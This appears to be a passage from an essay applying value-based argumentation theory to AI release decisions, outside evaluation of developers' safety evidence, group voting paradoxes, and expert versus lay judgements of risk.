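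The two audiences that put safety first accept *Safeguards* because they rank safety so highly, even though they also accept that those at risk cannot check the evidence for it. This result is stranger, since one would expect people who rank safety highly to be less willing to accept an argument whose evidence cannot be checked by those at risk. A parent who cares about a child's safety above everything else, for example, wants to see the crash tests for a car seat more than other people do.

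The problem comes from the label on *Safeguards*. The argument is labelled as one from safety because it answers an objection from safety, but accepting it protects nobody if it is false. The label protects an empirical claim from an objection to its evidence, much as labelling *No deadlier* a fact would have protected a claim about Waymo.

### Changing one label

An engineer might instead read *Unchecked* as a factual objection about how well the evidence supports *Safeguards*. Evidence that only the developer has examined is weaker than evidence that has passed an independent check, whatever anyone thinks the public is owed.

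The arguments, attacks and rankings have not changed, but *Unchecked* now defeats *Safeguards* for all six audiences because every reasonable audience ranks fact highest. All six therefore accept *Withhold*, while only the three that rank benefit above safety still accept *Release*.

We can see the effect more easily with three particular audiences, again with assigned rankings:

| Audience | Ranking, highest first | *Unchecked* as accountability | *Unchecked* as fact |
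|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Benefit, safety, accountability | Release | Release |
| Regulator | Safety, accountability, benefit | Release | Withhold |
| Members of the public | Accountability, safety, benefit | Withhold | Withhold |

The regulator's verdict changes even though its priorities don't. The developer still decides to release the model, but for a different reason. At first it could write that its safeguards answer the safety objection. Now it has to write something few companies would want to put their name to, that it will release the model despite an unanswered safety objection because it ranks the benefits above safety.

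Someone could also label *Unchecked* as a safety argument, because mistakes go unnoticed when nobody can look for them, and these mistakes could kill people. A business customer could label it as a benefit argument, since a model is less useful to people who can't tell how far to trust it.

| Value given to *Unchecked* | Rankings that accept *Release* |
|---|---|
| Fact | 3 of 6 |
| Safety | 3 of 6 |
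| Accountability | 5 of 6 |
| Benefit | 6 of 6 |

The label of safety has the same effect as the label of fact, because an attack between arguments with the same value always succeeds. The label of benefit makes the objection harmless, because every complete ranking blocks either *Unchecked*'s attack on *Safeguards* or *Withhold*'s attack on *Release*. Hal's justification survived in the first graph of the insulin dispute for the same reason.

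The value an objection is labelled with can therefore matter as much as how the audience ranks the values. For an audience that puts safety first, the label on this one objection determines whether the model is released.

### Adding an outside evaluator

The developer could answer *Unchecked* with Anthropic's reason for secrecy, that publishing the evidence would help malicious actors. As an argument from safety, this would not change any audience's verdict. The only audience that rejected *Release* in the original graph ranks accountability above safety, so the attack on *Unchecked* fails for that audience. If *Unchecked* is a fact, the attack fails for every audience.

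An outside check is much more effective:

- *Evaluator* (fact): an outside evaluator has examined the evidence and found that it supports *Safeguards*.

*Evaluator* attacks *Unchecked*, and nothing attacks *Evaluator*. The attack succeeds for every audience, whether *Unchecked* promotes accountability or states a fact. Under all six rankings, audiences therefore accept *Safeguards*, reject *Withhold* and accept *Release*. This makes *Release* objectively acceptable in this graph, which is the best result a developer can get.

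But *Evaluator* may not answer the whole of *Unchecked*, which combines two complaints:

- *No outside check* (fact): nobody independent has examined the evidence, so it is weak.
- *Right to check* (accountability): people who bear a risk are entitled to see why they should accept it, and these people cannot.

An evaluator's report answers *No outside check* but not *Right to check*, because the public still can't see the evidence. The earlier verdict was unanimous because we treated these two complaints as one. If we put both into the graph and let *Evaluator* attack only *No outside check*, the number of audiences that accept the release goes back to five of six. The audience that puts accountability first and benefit last still rejects it.

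A defender of outside evaluation could reply that people often accept checks made on their behalf. Airline passengers don't ask to see the manufacturer's confidential test results, because a certifier has seen them. This reply is reasonable, but it is an argument about what accountability requires, so it can't enter the graph as part of the evaluator's factual finding.

METR's real findings also only partly match *Evaluator*. In its May review, METR found that the report's evidence did not establish the conclusion. A developer who had put that review into the graph as *Evaluator* would have misreported it, since the finding attacks the evidence for *Safeguards* instead of defending it. In November METR agreed that the risk was low, but most of its best evidence was secret and open to several readings. It is a fact that METR examined the evidence and judged the risk low, but that judgement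 could be wrong.

Critics have also attacked METR's independence. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar connections would probably have to withdraw from an audit, and adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has.

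METR's record since then partly answers the charge about independence. Two months after Gyges wrote, METR published its view that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own warning threshold, which a reviewer that lacked independence would be unlikely to do. It had also reported the miscounted survey answer in May. The complaint about authority is harder to answer, because a reviewer can publish an unwelcome finding and still have no power to stop a release.

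In the graph, Gyges's complaint becomes an argument that attacks *Evaluator*, and the result depends on its label. If "this evaluator is too close to the company to be reliable" is a fact and nobody answers it, it defeats *Evaluator*. This reinstates the original objection, and *Release* is then acceptable under five rankings if *Unchecked* promotes accountability and under three if it is a fact. If somebody files the complaint under accountability, it can't defeat *Evaluator*, which is a factual argument, and *Release* is still acceptable under all six rankings. If METR's defenders deny the charge with another factual argument, the two attack each other, as in the dispute over whether Carla had plenty of insulin.

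### Who chooses the labels

Bench-Capon's definition includes a function that assigns each argument a value, but does not specify who chooses the function. In practice the developer usually chooses first, because it writes the safety case and keeps the record of objections. The developer in the example would gain by labelling *Unchecked* as an accountability argument. It would gain even more by also labelling *Safeguards* as a fact, because *Unchecked* could then defeat *Safeguards* only if it were a fact too. With both labels in place, an audience with any of the six rankings would accept *Release* without any outside evaluator.

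This can happen even when everyone acts in good faith. A communications department will read a complaint about secret evidence as a request for openness, while an engineer will read it as a doubt about the evidence, so the verdict may depend on who receives the complaint.

Anthropic's reason for its redactions, keeping information from rival developers, can be linked to more than one value. People who mainly fear a race to build more powerful AI may see it as promoting safety, while those who think the company is protecting its lead may see it as promoting commercial benefit. Both descriptions could be accurate, and the public cannot read the redacted passages to judge which fits better.

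Anthropic can also shape the argument in other ways. It set the threshold for automated research, changed it between the two reports, and then assessed its own models. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested an external review of the August report but had not done so when the report came out.

The critic could choose the label instead. Critics know best what they meant, but every critic would have a reason to label their objection factual, because no ranking of values can block a factual attack.

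An outside evaluator has less to gain from the choice, and METR already does some of this sorting. It listed its criticisms of the February report under analytical rigour, adequacy of information and recommendations for reducing risk. These headings suit a technical review, but *Right to check* doesn't clearly fit under any of them. A reviewer whose task is to assess evidence may treat an objection about entitlement as one about evidence, or leave it out.

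The agreed scope of an evaluation can exclude an objection before anyone labels it. In November 2026 OpenAI began its own programme with four outside assessors, and *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published by OpenAI, describes protocols that start with setting the scope. One of the four will spend six weeks studying whether the company's internal tests capture behaviours such as deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. This work is useful, but it would not answer someone worried mainly about biological weapons. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

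A better way to label an objection is to ask the objector what would remove it. Someone who says "let an independent expert look at the evidence" has made a factual objection, which *Evaluator* may resolve. Someone who would still object after a favourable report has made an objection from accountability. Many people will hold both objections, in which case the graph should contain two arguments. As with standards of proof, it helps to record the answers in advance, so that the developer can't claim to have answered an objection that nobody made.

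Some objections will stay ambiguous even then. The parties can run the calculation once for each plausible label and see whose verdict changes. In the three-audience example, the developer releases the model and the members of the public oppose the release under either label, so neither needs to settle what kind of objection *Unchecked* is. The regulator's verdict depends on the label, so it needs to choose one and should give its reasons in the published decision, where the other two can challenge them.

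## When several audiences must reach one verdict

The developer, the regulator and the members of the public can each reach their own verdict on a new AI model, but the developer will either release it or not. Suppose a board with a seat for each audience has to decide, using the same four arguments, in which *Withhold* attacks *Release*, *Safeguards* attacks *Withhold*, and *Unchecked* attacks *Safeguards*. The board could reach opposite decisions depending on whether it looks for preferences that its members share, votes on how to rank the values, or votes only on the release.

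### The preferences that a release needs

A person can find out whether they can accept *Release* without settling a complete ranking of values. In *Audiences in argumentation frameworks*, Bench-Capon, Doutre and Dunne (2007) work backwards from the arguments someone wants to accept to the preferences those arguments require. They sort the arguments into desired ones, optional ones that the person will accept if they help, and rejected ones. A position contains all the desired arguments and perhaps some optional ones. There must be at least one audience for which the position is free of conflict, answers every attack on its members, and includes only optional arguments that help to defend a desired one. A position can be smaller than a preferred extension because it leaves out arguments the person doesn't need.

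A dialogue between a proponent and an opponent builds the position. The proponent puts forward the desired arguments without stating any preferences, and the opponent names an argument that defeats one of them. The proponent then tries four replies in order:

1. Add an optional argument that is certain to defeat the attacker, given the preferences stated so far, and that fits with the rest of the position.
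2. Rank the target's value above the attacker's.
3. Add an optional argument and rank its value above the attacker's.
4. Add an optional argument that conflicts with the position, along with the preferences that remove the conflict.

The proponent wins when the opponent has no attacks left. Bench-Capon and colleagues prove that every dialogue the proponent wins produces a position, and that if a position exists, some dialogue will produce it.

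Suppose that *Release* is desired and *Safeguards* is optional. The opponent plays *Withhold*, and the proponent answers with *Safeguards*, which defeats *Withhold* under every ranking because both promote safety. The opponent then plays *Unchecked*. Nothing attacks *Unchecked*, so the proponent has to rank safety above accountability. The proponent reaches the position {*Release*, *Safeguards*} without having to rank benefit.

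Someone who doesn't trust the safeguards can reject *Safeguards* from the start. They can then answer *Withhold* only by ranking benefit above safety, which gives the position {*Release*}. An audience with a complete ranking therefore accepts *Release* exactly when it ranks benefit above safety or safety above accountability, which is why only one of the six rankings led to rejection.

(The four replies come in this order to keep the proponent's options open, but here the order doesn't help. Ranking benefit above safety straight away takes one preference and no extra argument, while starting with *Safeguards* takes one preference and leaves an extra argument to defend.)

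Stated preferences are binding, so a developer that ranks safety above accountability to protect *Safeguards* can't later use an argument from accountability to defeat one from safety.

Finding a ranking that accepts one particular argument can take a very long search, but Bench-Capon and colleagues give a fast procedure for working out a person's preferences from the whole set of arguments they accept. A board member who accepts exactly *Unchecked*, *Withhold* and *Release* must rank benefit above safety, because *Withhold* would otherwise defeat *Release*. The same member must rank accountability above safety, because *Safeguards* would otherwise survive and defeat *Withhold*. (As published, the procedure returns only the preference for benefit over safety in this example, so it needs a small correction.)

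### A position that two people can share

Two people can put their demands into one position and see which preferences they would both need. Bench-Capon and colleagues do this for Hal and Carla, with four values instead of two: Hal's life, Carla's life, Hal's wealth and Carla's wealth. Hal wants to take the insulin, Carla wants compensation, and both have money. The opponent objects that taking the insulin costs Carla money, so the proponent ranks Hal's life above Carla's wealth. The opponent then objects that compensation costs Hal money, so the proponent ranks Carla's life above Hal's wealth, which leaves no attacks.

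Anyone with these two preferences can accept both demands. The only people who don't hold both preferences are those who put all of one person's interests above all of the other's. Hal and Carla don't have to agree about whose life matters more, because their joint position doesn't depend on it.

Bench-Capon and colleagues say that two audiences have "grounds for agreement" over an argument if each could complete its ranking of values so that it accepts the argument, or if neither could. They considered requiring one complete ranking that suited both audiences, but decided this was too restrictive because people with opposite preferences may still accept the same argument.

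### Persuading and deliberating

How a group looks for agreement depends on whose preferences count. Bench-Capon's *Agreeing to Differ* describes a persuasion game in which only the listener may state preferences, because the speaker has to convince the listener. The speaker may even use an argument they find unconvincing. Bench-Capon thinks this can still be sincere, since the speaker believes the conclusion for other reasons.

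That seems too generous for a safety case. A developer that ranks benefit first and safety last rejects *Safeguards*, but could still use it to persuade a regulator that puts safety first. The regulator would reasonably assume that the developer believed its own safety argument. The regulator should therefore ask whether the developer would still release the model if the safeguards failed.

Sometimes each side persuades the other. In the insulin dispute, once the graph includes the danger to Carla, only people who rank property above life can accept that Hal was justified or insist that he pay. Anyone who defends one of these claims must therefore accept the other.

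In deliberation, nobody's preferences have priority, and the group has to construct shared ones. *Distinctive features of persuasion and deliberation dialogues* illustrates how this differs from persuasion with three colleagues choosing a restaurant. Harry wants Thai food, George wants good food as cheaply as possible, and Jane wants good food that is healthy. In the persuasion case, Harry gets the others to go to the Thai restaurant by showing Jane that the food is healthy and George that, even with the cab fare, it costs no more than the Italian restaurant.

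When the same three people, with the same tastes, deliberate, they choose the Italian restaurant. They agree to look for good food, atmosphere and wine, and use the shorter journey to break the tie. Of these criteria, only good food was in anyone's private rule for choosing a restaurant. In the persuasion dialogue, the Thai restaurant only had to pass George's and Jane's tests, and nobody had to ask which restaurant would suit the group best.

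A release board can make the same mistake by treating its meeting as a chance for the developer to persuade everyone. It may then approve an acceptable plan without considering whether a slower or smaller release would suit all its members better.

Kirchev, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Demonstrating the Distinctions Between Persuasion and Deliberation Dialogues*, built software that runs both kinds of dialogue. Its deliberations end only when everyone accepts the same option and the agreed rule supports that option without relying on private preferences. While building it, they found that the earlier rules gave participants no way to object to an option they disliked, so they added one. The software reproduces the restaurant conversations, but it follows a fixed sequence of moves, so it doesn't show that a real group would find a shared rule.

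### A majority that goes round in a circle

If deliberation fails, the board can vote. Suppose that the developer and the regulator keep their rankings from the earlier example, and that the third seat goes to the developer's customers:

| Audience | Ranking, highest first | Arguments accepted | Why it accepts *Release* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Benefit, safety, accountability | *Unchecked*, *Safeguards*, *Release* | The safeguards are sufficient, and benefit outranks the danger anyway |
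| Regulator | Safety, accountability, benefit | *Unchecked*, *Safeguards*, *Release* | The safeguards are sufficient |
| Customers | Accountability, benefit, safety | *Unchecked*, *Withhold*, *Release* | Benefit outranks the danger |

The developer and the customers rank benefit above safety. The developer and the regulator rank safety above accountability. The regulator and the customers rank accountability above benefit. Each preference wins by two votes to one, but together they form a cycle, so the board has no majority ranking. This is Condorcet's paradox, named after the French mathematician who described it in the eighteenth century.

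All three nevertheless accept *Release*. The circle of majority preferences doesn't affect this verdict because no argument from accountability attacks one from benefit, or the reverse. The board doesn't need to compare those two values, so either of the other two majority preferences is enough to support a release.

If the board decides that *Unchecked* is a factual objection, the regulator rejects *Release*, as before, and the vote is two to one.

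The circle does matter if the board has to choose between three incompatible plans: release the model now (benefit), withhold it (safety), or first let the public inspect the evidence (accountability). Each plan attacks the other two, and each audience accepts only the plan that promotes its highest value. By majority vote, releasing defeats withholding, withholding defeats inspection, and inspection defeats releasing. Under Dung's method, a circle of three defeats leaves no plan the board can accept, even though every member has a clear preference.

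### Why a better voting rule does not remove the problem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting rule can entirely avoid this kind of trouble. Lisowski, Doutre and Grandi (2019), in *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, apply his theorem to audiences. The theorem concerns rules that take any set of individual rankings of three or more options and always return a group ranking. No such rule meets all of these conditions:

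- **Unanimity**: if everyone ranks one value above another, so does the group.
- **Independence**: the group's order of two values depends only on how each member orders those two.
- **No dictator**: there is no member whose ranking the group always adopts.

Majority voting on pairs of values meets all three conditions, but it sometimes produces a cycle instead of a ranking. Two values can't form a cycle, so an odd number of people could rank life and property in the insulin dispute by simple majority.

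A group can also vote on which attacks succeed and keep those with enough support. Members don't have to reveal their rankings, which some may prefer to keep private. But the group may end up with a set of attacks that no ranking could produce, as with the ring of three plans.

Lisowski and colleagues show that changing the required share of votes doesn't solve this. Suppose arguments attack one another in a ring, each argument has its own value, and each attack succeeds for only one member. A group that requires more than one vote to keep an attack will drop them all. No ranking of values could produce that result, because it would have to place each value above the one before it, all the way round the ring.

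They also use Arrow's theorem to rule out better methods of voting on attacks. When three plans each promote a different value and all attack one another, a member's whole ranking of the values can be worked out from the attacks that succeed for that member. So a method of combining members' attacks that met the three conditions, and whose result always fitted some ranking, would also be a method of combining rankings that met them. Arrow proved that no such method exists.

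One compromise is to ask each member which attacks succeed, find a ranking of values that fits that member's answers, combine the members' rankings, and apply the combined ranking to the argument graph. At least one ranking then always supports the outcome. The method still has to break one of Arrow's conditions, and several rankings may fit the same member's answers.

Their own example shows how much this can matter. Three experts consider whether to ban diesel cars, and they combine their rankings with the Borda rule, which here gives a value three points for each first place, two for each second and one for each third:

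| Value | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic viability | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Social fairness | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Environmental responsibility | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Infrastructure efficiency | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The argument for the ban promotes environmental responsibility. An argument from fairness attacks it because artisans could not afford new cars. Someone proposes a subsidy for the artisans, but the objection that there is no money defeats it. Fairness outranks the environment by five points to four, so the group rejects the ban.

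Now suppose that Expert 2 puts infrastructure third and fairness last. Lisowski and colleagues point out that the same attacks would succeed for this expert, so we can't tell from the expert's answers which ranking is the real one. But fairness now ties with the environment at four points, and the tie-breaking rule in the example favours the environment, so the attack on the ban fails and the group accepts it. None of the experts has changed their mind about whether fairness matters more than the environment, yet the group's decision has changed because the Borda rule breaks the independence condition.

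Lisowski and colleagues assume that everyone agrees on which value each argument promotes, and they leave disagreement about this to future work. A release board can't assume such agreement, so it should settle which values the arguments promote before it votes on anything else.

### Voting on the verdict or on the reasons

The board could avoid Arrow's theorem by voting only on whether to release the model. With two options and an odd number of members, a majority vote always gives an answer. But that answer may conflict with the majority's view of the reasons.

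To see how, give the developer's seat to the members of the public, who rank accountability first, then safety, then benefit, and treat *Unchecked* as an argument from accountability again:

| Question | Regulator | Customers | Public | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does benefit outrank safety? | No | Yes | No | No |
| Does safety outrank accountability? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Should the developer release the model? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

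*Release* is accepted only if the answer to at least one of the first two questions is yes. A majority answers no to each question, yet a majority also votes for release. The majority preferences don't form a cycle this time. They put accountability first, then safety, then benefit, which is the public's ranking and the only one of the six under which *Release* is rejected. The board therefore withholds the model if it votes on the values but releases the model if it votes on the verdict.

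Such conflicts are known as the discursive dilemma. Lisowski and colleagues note that their own problem is similar, because combining rankings and combining attacks can give different results. For this board, though, voting on the attacks gives the same result as voting on the values. The attacks by *Unchecked* on *Safeguards* and by *Withhold* on *Release* each succeed for two of the three members, so the board would keep both attacks and withhold the model.

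Neither way of voting is always better. If the board votes on the verdict, it reaches the outcome most members want, and members can cooperate without settling deep disagreements. But it can't publish a majority opinion explaining its decision, because most members reject each available explanation. That matters little for a single decision, but a regulator that has to treat many developers consistently needs reasons it can apply to the next case. If the board votes on values, it will have those reasons, but it may have to make a decision that most of its members oppose.

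A unanimous verdict can be fragile if the audiences reach it for different reasons. When the developer, the regulator and the customers all accepted *Release*, the regulator relied entirely on *Safeguards*. If the safeguards were later shown not to work, the regulator would change its verdict and the other two would not. The board's decision should record which arguments each member relied on, so that everyone knows which discoveries would require the board to reconsider.

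### Jiminy, a council inside the machine

In *Building Jiminy Cricket*, Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2018) propose that an AI system reconcile its stakeholders' views itself, while it is running, through a "moral council" of software representatives. If all the stakeholders agree that an action is ethical, the system takes it. Otherwise it has to weigh their arguments. Liao and colleagues don't want it to decide by majority or to always rank one stakeholder, such as the law, above another.

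In their example, a smart home detects a teenager smoking marijuana where this is illegal. The home can take no action, tell the parents, or tell both the parents and the police. The family argues that telling the parents is enough, and the manufacturer argues that the home should protect its customers' privacy. The law's argument is that the home should alert the police. The teenager could reply that medical use is legal, but the home has detected that the smoking is recreational.

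The system first ignores the values and uses Dung's method to find two preferred extensions, one for calling the police and one against. It then compares the values each promotes, ranking legality first and health last. If it compares the highest value on each side, legality wins and the home calls the police. If it compares the lowest, the sides tie because both include an argument from health.

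Liao and colleagues assume somebody has already supplied the order of values. This leaves out the hardest part of the problem, since the family and the legal system would probably supply different orders. Ranking legality first also comes close to the fixed priority for the law that Liao and colleagues wanted to avoid.

The release decision shows another weakness of the method. Jiminy uses values only to choose between preferred extensions, and the graph for the release has just one when we ignore values, {*Unchecked*, *Withhold*}. The regulator, the customers and the public do not all agree, so with them on the board the system would withhold the model without considering anyone's values. It would do the same with a board of six members, one for each possible ranking, although five of them would accept the release.

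*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a thesis that builds on Jiminy, identifies several of its practical limits, including that constructing and evaluating the arguments takes a lot of computing and that Jiminy cannot handle uncertainty about an action's consequences. The thesis combines a modified version of Jiminy with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, and tests the combination on a simulated driverless taxi. The taxi can learn to account for later consequences as well as its stakeholders' norms.

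The thesis also warns that storing stakeholders' arguments inside a system could expose sensitive information, and that people who have to make all their knowledge explicit may refuse to take part. A release board would face the same difficulty with a developer that wants to keep its evidence secret. Asking members only which attacks succeed would reveal less, but as the diesel example shows, those answers may not determine how members rank the values.

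## Should any audience's ranking have priority?

Jiminy could reconcile its stakeholders only after someone had supplied an order of values, and a release board also needs one when its members' rankings lead to different verdicts. A statute can set the order for the officials who apply it, and a vote can set it for a group that has agreed to vote. But legislators and voters still have to decide whose priorities deserve the most weight.

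On the imaginary railway, the operator ranks access to transport above life, and the residents beside the track rank life above access. One could refuse to choose between them, or appeal to what all reasonable people would accept. One could also give priority to the experts, to the people who might die in a collision, or to the operator that would be held responsible for it.

### Nobody's ranking

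Bench-Capon's model gives neither the operator's ranking nor the residents' ranking priority, and Searle's account of rational disagreement is a good reason to keep it that way. Neither party has made a mistake about the world, so an analyst who declared one ranking correct would be presenting their own preference as logic. Both parties can also trust a neutral description of their dispute, which helps if they want to look for a compromise.

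Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, the Dutch founders of a rival theory of argument called pragma-dialectics, criticized this kind of neutrality in a 1995 article. They objected that Perelman counts an argument as sound if it succeeds with the audience it addresses. There could then be as many standards of reasonableness as there are audiences, and a racist speech that succeeded at a rally of racists would be sound.

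They aimed this charge at Perelman, but it mostly doesn't apply to the formal model he inspired. The four arguments about releasing an AI model can form 16 different sets, but the six rankings yield only three of them. Anyone who accepts *Safeguards* and *Withhold* together is wrong under every ranking. An audience can also be wrong by its own ranking, for example if it puts accountability above safety but accepts *Safeguards* because it likes the developer. Persuading an audience of an argument is therefore not enough to make the argument acceptable to that audience.

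The charge does hold against the rankings themselves. If an operator ranks punctuality above its passengers' lives, the model determines which arguments it should accept in the same way as for any other audience. Bench-Capon assumes that every value in a dispute is a good, and any ordering of those values counts as an audience unless somebody removes it from *P*, the set of audiences.

Pragma-dialectics also has trouble settling whose ranking should have priority. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst judge a discussion by ten rules, including that parties must defend their claims when asked and must not stop the other side from raising doubts. An operator that hid the version records would break these rules. But a discussion resolves a disagreement only if the parties share enough starting points, and an operator and a resident who obey all ten rules may still share no view on how to rank access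 against life.

The practical problem with neutrality is worse than the philosophical one. The railway line will either open this summer or stay shut. If the analyst reports two verdicts without choosing between them, the operator's ranking prevails, because the operator runs the trains. An AI developer has the same advantage if it can release a model without anyone's permission.

### An audience of all reasonable people

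Perelman hoped to judge between audiences by appealing to a universal audience of all reasonable people. He distinguished convincing this audience from persuading a particular one. The universal audience isn't an actual group, so a speaker has to construct it, starting from what they know about other people and trying to set aside the differences they are aware of. The philosopher James Crosswhite later described some ways to do this. A speaker can ignore the local features of the actual audience, leave out members who are prejudiced or can't follow the argument, add other audiences, and ask whether the argument would still convince people at another time.

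Suppose the railway operator is writing to a town council. It might first argue that the line will bring visitors to the town's summer festival. Once it adds residents of other towns and passengers twenty years from now to its audience, it can no longer use that argument. The lack of other public transport is still a reason to open the line, and the higher risk of a collision is still a reason to wait.

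However, this procedure does not rank access and life. Perelman thought that a speaker could address facts and presumptions to the universal audience, but he assigned hierarchies of values to particular audiences. He thought values such as justice seem universal only as long as they stay vague. All reasonable people may agree that life and access both matter but disagree about which matters more.

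Speakers may also model the universal audience on themselves. Perelman admitted that each culture, and even each person, has its own conception of this audience, and that a speaker can always disqualify people who disagree. An operator that is sure all reasonable people favour an early opening will conclude that the protesting residents are unreasonable.

George Christie, who argued with Coleman about the insulin case, accepts that there is more than one ideal audience. *The Notion of an Ideal Audience in Legal Argument* (2000) contrasts lawyers whose audience expects general principles to decide cases with lawyers whose audience starts from the facts of each case and distrusts broad rules. Two judges may therefore both write for all reasonable people and still disagree. This explains why some legal disputes last so long, but it gives a judge no way to end them.

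The philosopher Christopher Tindale offers a more useful reading in *Acts of Arguing* (1999), where the universal audience is derived from the particular one. On this reading, the operator should ask whether these residents would accept its argument if they were well informed and trying to be fair. That makes objectors harder to dismiss, because the operator has to begin with real people who can reply. But it also means there is no single standard for everybody, and fair-minded residents may still rank life first.

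Bench-Capon and Dunne's formal counterpart to the universal audience is objective acceptability, which requires that every audience accept an argument. Among the four arguments about the AI model, only *Unchecked* is acceptable under all six rankings. In the speed camera debate, every audience accepts *Privacy* and *Cost*, but no policy is acceptable to all of them. In both graphs, the arguments that nothing attacks are objections. A government that acted only on objectively acceptable arguments would install no cameras and educate no drivers, which favors people who accept the present number of deaths.

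### Experts

In *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), Stephen Breyer, who joined the US Supreme Court the following year, argued that experts should have more say over risk. One of his examples was a toxic waste dump in New Hampshire, from a case he had heard as an appeal judge. The parties had cleaned up most of the site and were fighting over a last stage that would cost $9.3 million. It would raise the number of days a year on which children could safely eat small amounts of the soil from 70 to 245, but the site was a swamp where no children played.

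Breyer thought that the public misjudges risks and that Congress and the regulators respond to the public, so that money goes to small dangers while large ones continue. He proposed that a small group of experienced civil servants, partly insulated from politics, set priorities across agencies. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein drew on psychology to support a similar view in *Risk and Reason* (2002). People judge how likely a danger is by how easily they can think of an example, and when an outcome frightens them they pay little attention to how improbable it is.

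The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues ran the best-known comparison of experts and laypeople in the late 1970s. They asked 40 members of the League of Women Voters, 30 students, 25 members of a business club and 15 risk experts to judge the risk of 30 activities and technologies. These are some of the resulting ranks, where 1 is the riskiest:

| | League members | Students | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
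| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Police work | 8 | 8 | 17 |
| Surgery | 10 | 11 | 5 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 7 |

The experts' judgements had a correlation of 0.92 with the number of deaths a year, compared with about 0.6 at most for the laypeople. This is weaker support for Breyer than it looks, because when Slovic asked the League members and students to estimate how many people each activity kills in an average year, they gave nuclear power the lowest figure. They evidently had some other reason for ranking it first. Slovic found that lay judgements also reflect dread, whether people chose to run the risk, and whether a single accident could kill a great many people. Someone can think an imposed death is worse than a death from mountain climbing without being wrong about how many people die.

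Still, part of the gap was about facts. Many of the laypeople expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people in an especially bad year, and an expert could challenge that with evidence. Fifteen experts are also too few to represent a profession. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed nine studies of this kind in 2001 and found little good evidence that experts judge risks differently from the public, or more accurately.

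In a 2006 reply to Sunstein, the Yale law professor Dan Kahan, Slovic and others argued that people's views of risk express their vision of a good society, so a government that hands these questions to experts ignores its citizens' values as well as their mistakes. In 2012 Kahan and colleagues published a survey of 1,540 American adults about climate change. Concern fell very slightly as scientific literacy and skill with numbers rose, but it should have risen if people were unconcerned because they did not understand the science. People with egalitarian and communal values were more worried than people who favoured hierarchy and individualism, and the gap was widest among those who knew the most science.

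This result supports Sunstein more than Kahan. The damage a warmer climate will do does not depend on anyone's taste for hierarchy, so at least some of these people had ranked their other values above fact. Sunstein answered in 2006 that a democracy should respond to its citizens' values but need not respond to the factual errors those values produce. Slovic's nuclear result is better evidence for respecting lay judgement, because the laypeople objected without overestimating the usual number of deaths.

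Opinion about AI has begun to divide in a similar way. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned about this has risen from 42% in 2023 to 61% now, while the share of conservatives has barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Liberals' basic values probably haven't changed that much in about three years. They may have learned more about the danger or be taking cues from politicians and the media. The poll can't distinguish these explanations, but neither involves a lasting difference in how the two groups rank safety.

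Experts can be wishful thinkers too. Slovic's group found that people who like a technology tend to judge its benefits high and its risks low, although many useful technologies are dangerous. Members of the British Toxicology Society showed the same pattern. It is reasonable to give experts priority on factual arguments if they show their evidence, but knowing how often trains collide doesn't qualify an engineer to decide whether access matters more than life.

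### When the experts disagree about a kidney

Pancho Tolchinsky, Sanjay Modgil and colleagues designed ProCLAIM, a system for disputes in which the experts already share a value. Its main use is in organ transplants. Doctors at the donor's hospital may judge an organ unfit and discard it, even though a transplant team elsewhere would have used it safely. ProCLAIM lets software agents representing both hospitals argue about the organ before anyone discards it.

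A mediator program shows the agents which kinds of argument are relevant and checks their submissions against medical guidelines. It can admit an argument that departs from the guidelines if earlier cases support it or if the doctor making it has a good enough reputation. The mediator then arranges the arguments in a graph like Dung's. Suppose one hospital argues that a lung is unfit because the donor smoked for many years, and another argues that it is fit because the donor had no chronic lung disease. These two arguments attack each other. The mediator checks the guidelines, the results of similar transplants and its record of each source's reliability for a reason to prefer one argument. If it finds a reason, it removes the weaker argument's attack on the other.

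ProCLAIM can prefer the person with the better record, which fills a gap in Bench-Capon's model, where no ranking could settle the factual dispute over Carla's insulin. Somebody still has to specify what happens when the guidelines support one argument and the past cases support the other. A hospital that always follows its guidelines will never learn that they are too strict, but a small number of successful cases may be due to luck.

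Giving experts priority works well here because every argument concerns whether the transplant would be safe for the recipient. It works less well when calling a transplant "safe" also means deciding how much risk is acceptable, because surgeons can estimate the risk but the patient bears the consequences. For example, a patient who expects to live for years on dialysis may refuse a kidney with a 10% chance of infecting them, while a patient who will die within a week without a new liver may accept one with the same risk.

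### Those who bear the risk

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from the premise that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others. He does not treat this right as absolute, because then nobody could drive a car, light a stove or build a railway, all of which put strangers in some danger. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), he proposes that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only if it belongs to a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. For example, I may endanger you slightly by driving because you may do the same to me and we both gain from the roads.

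Whether a system works to someone's advantage depends partly on what that person values. A railway clearly benefits a resident who has no car, but may be worth nothing to one who never leaves the village. Hansson's principle therefore seems to require using the risk-bearers' own value rankings, and an operator can't satisfy it by pointing out that the average resident benefits.

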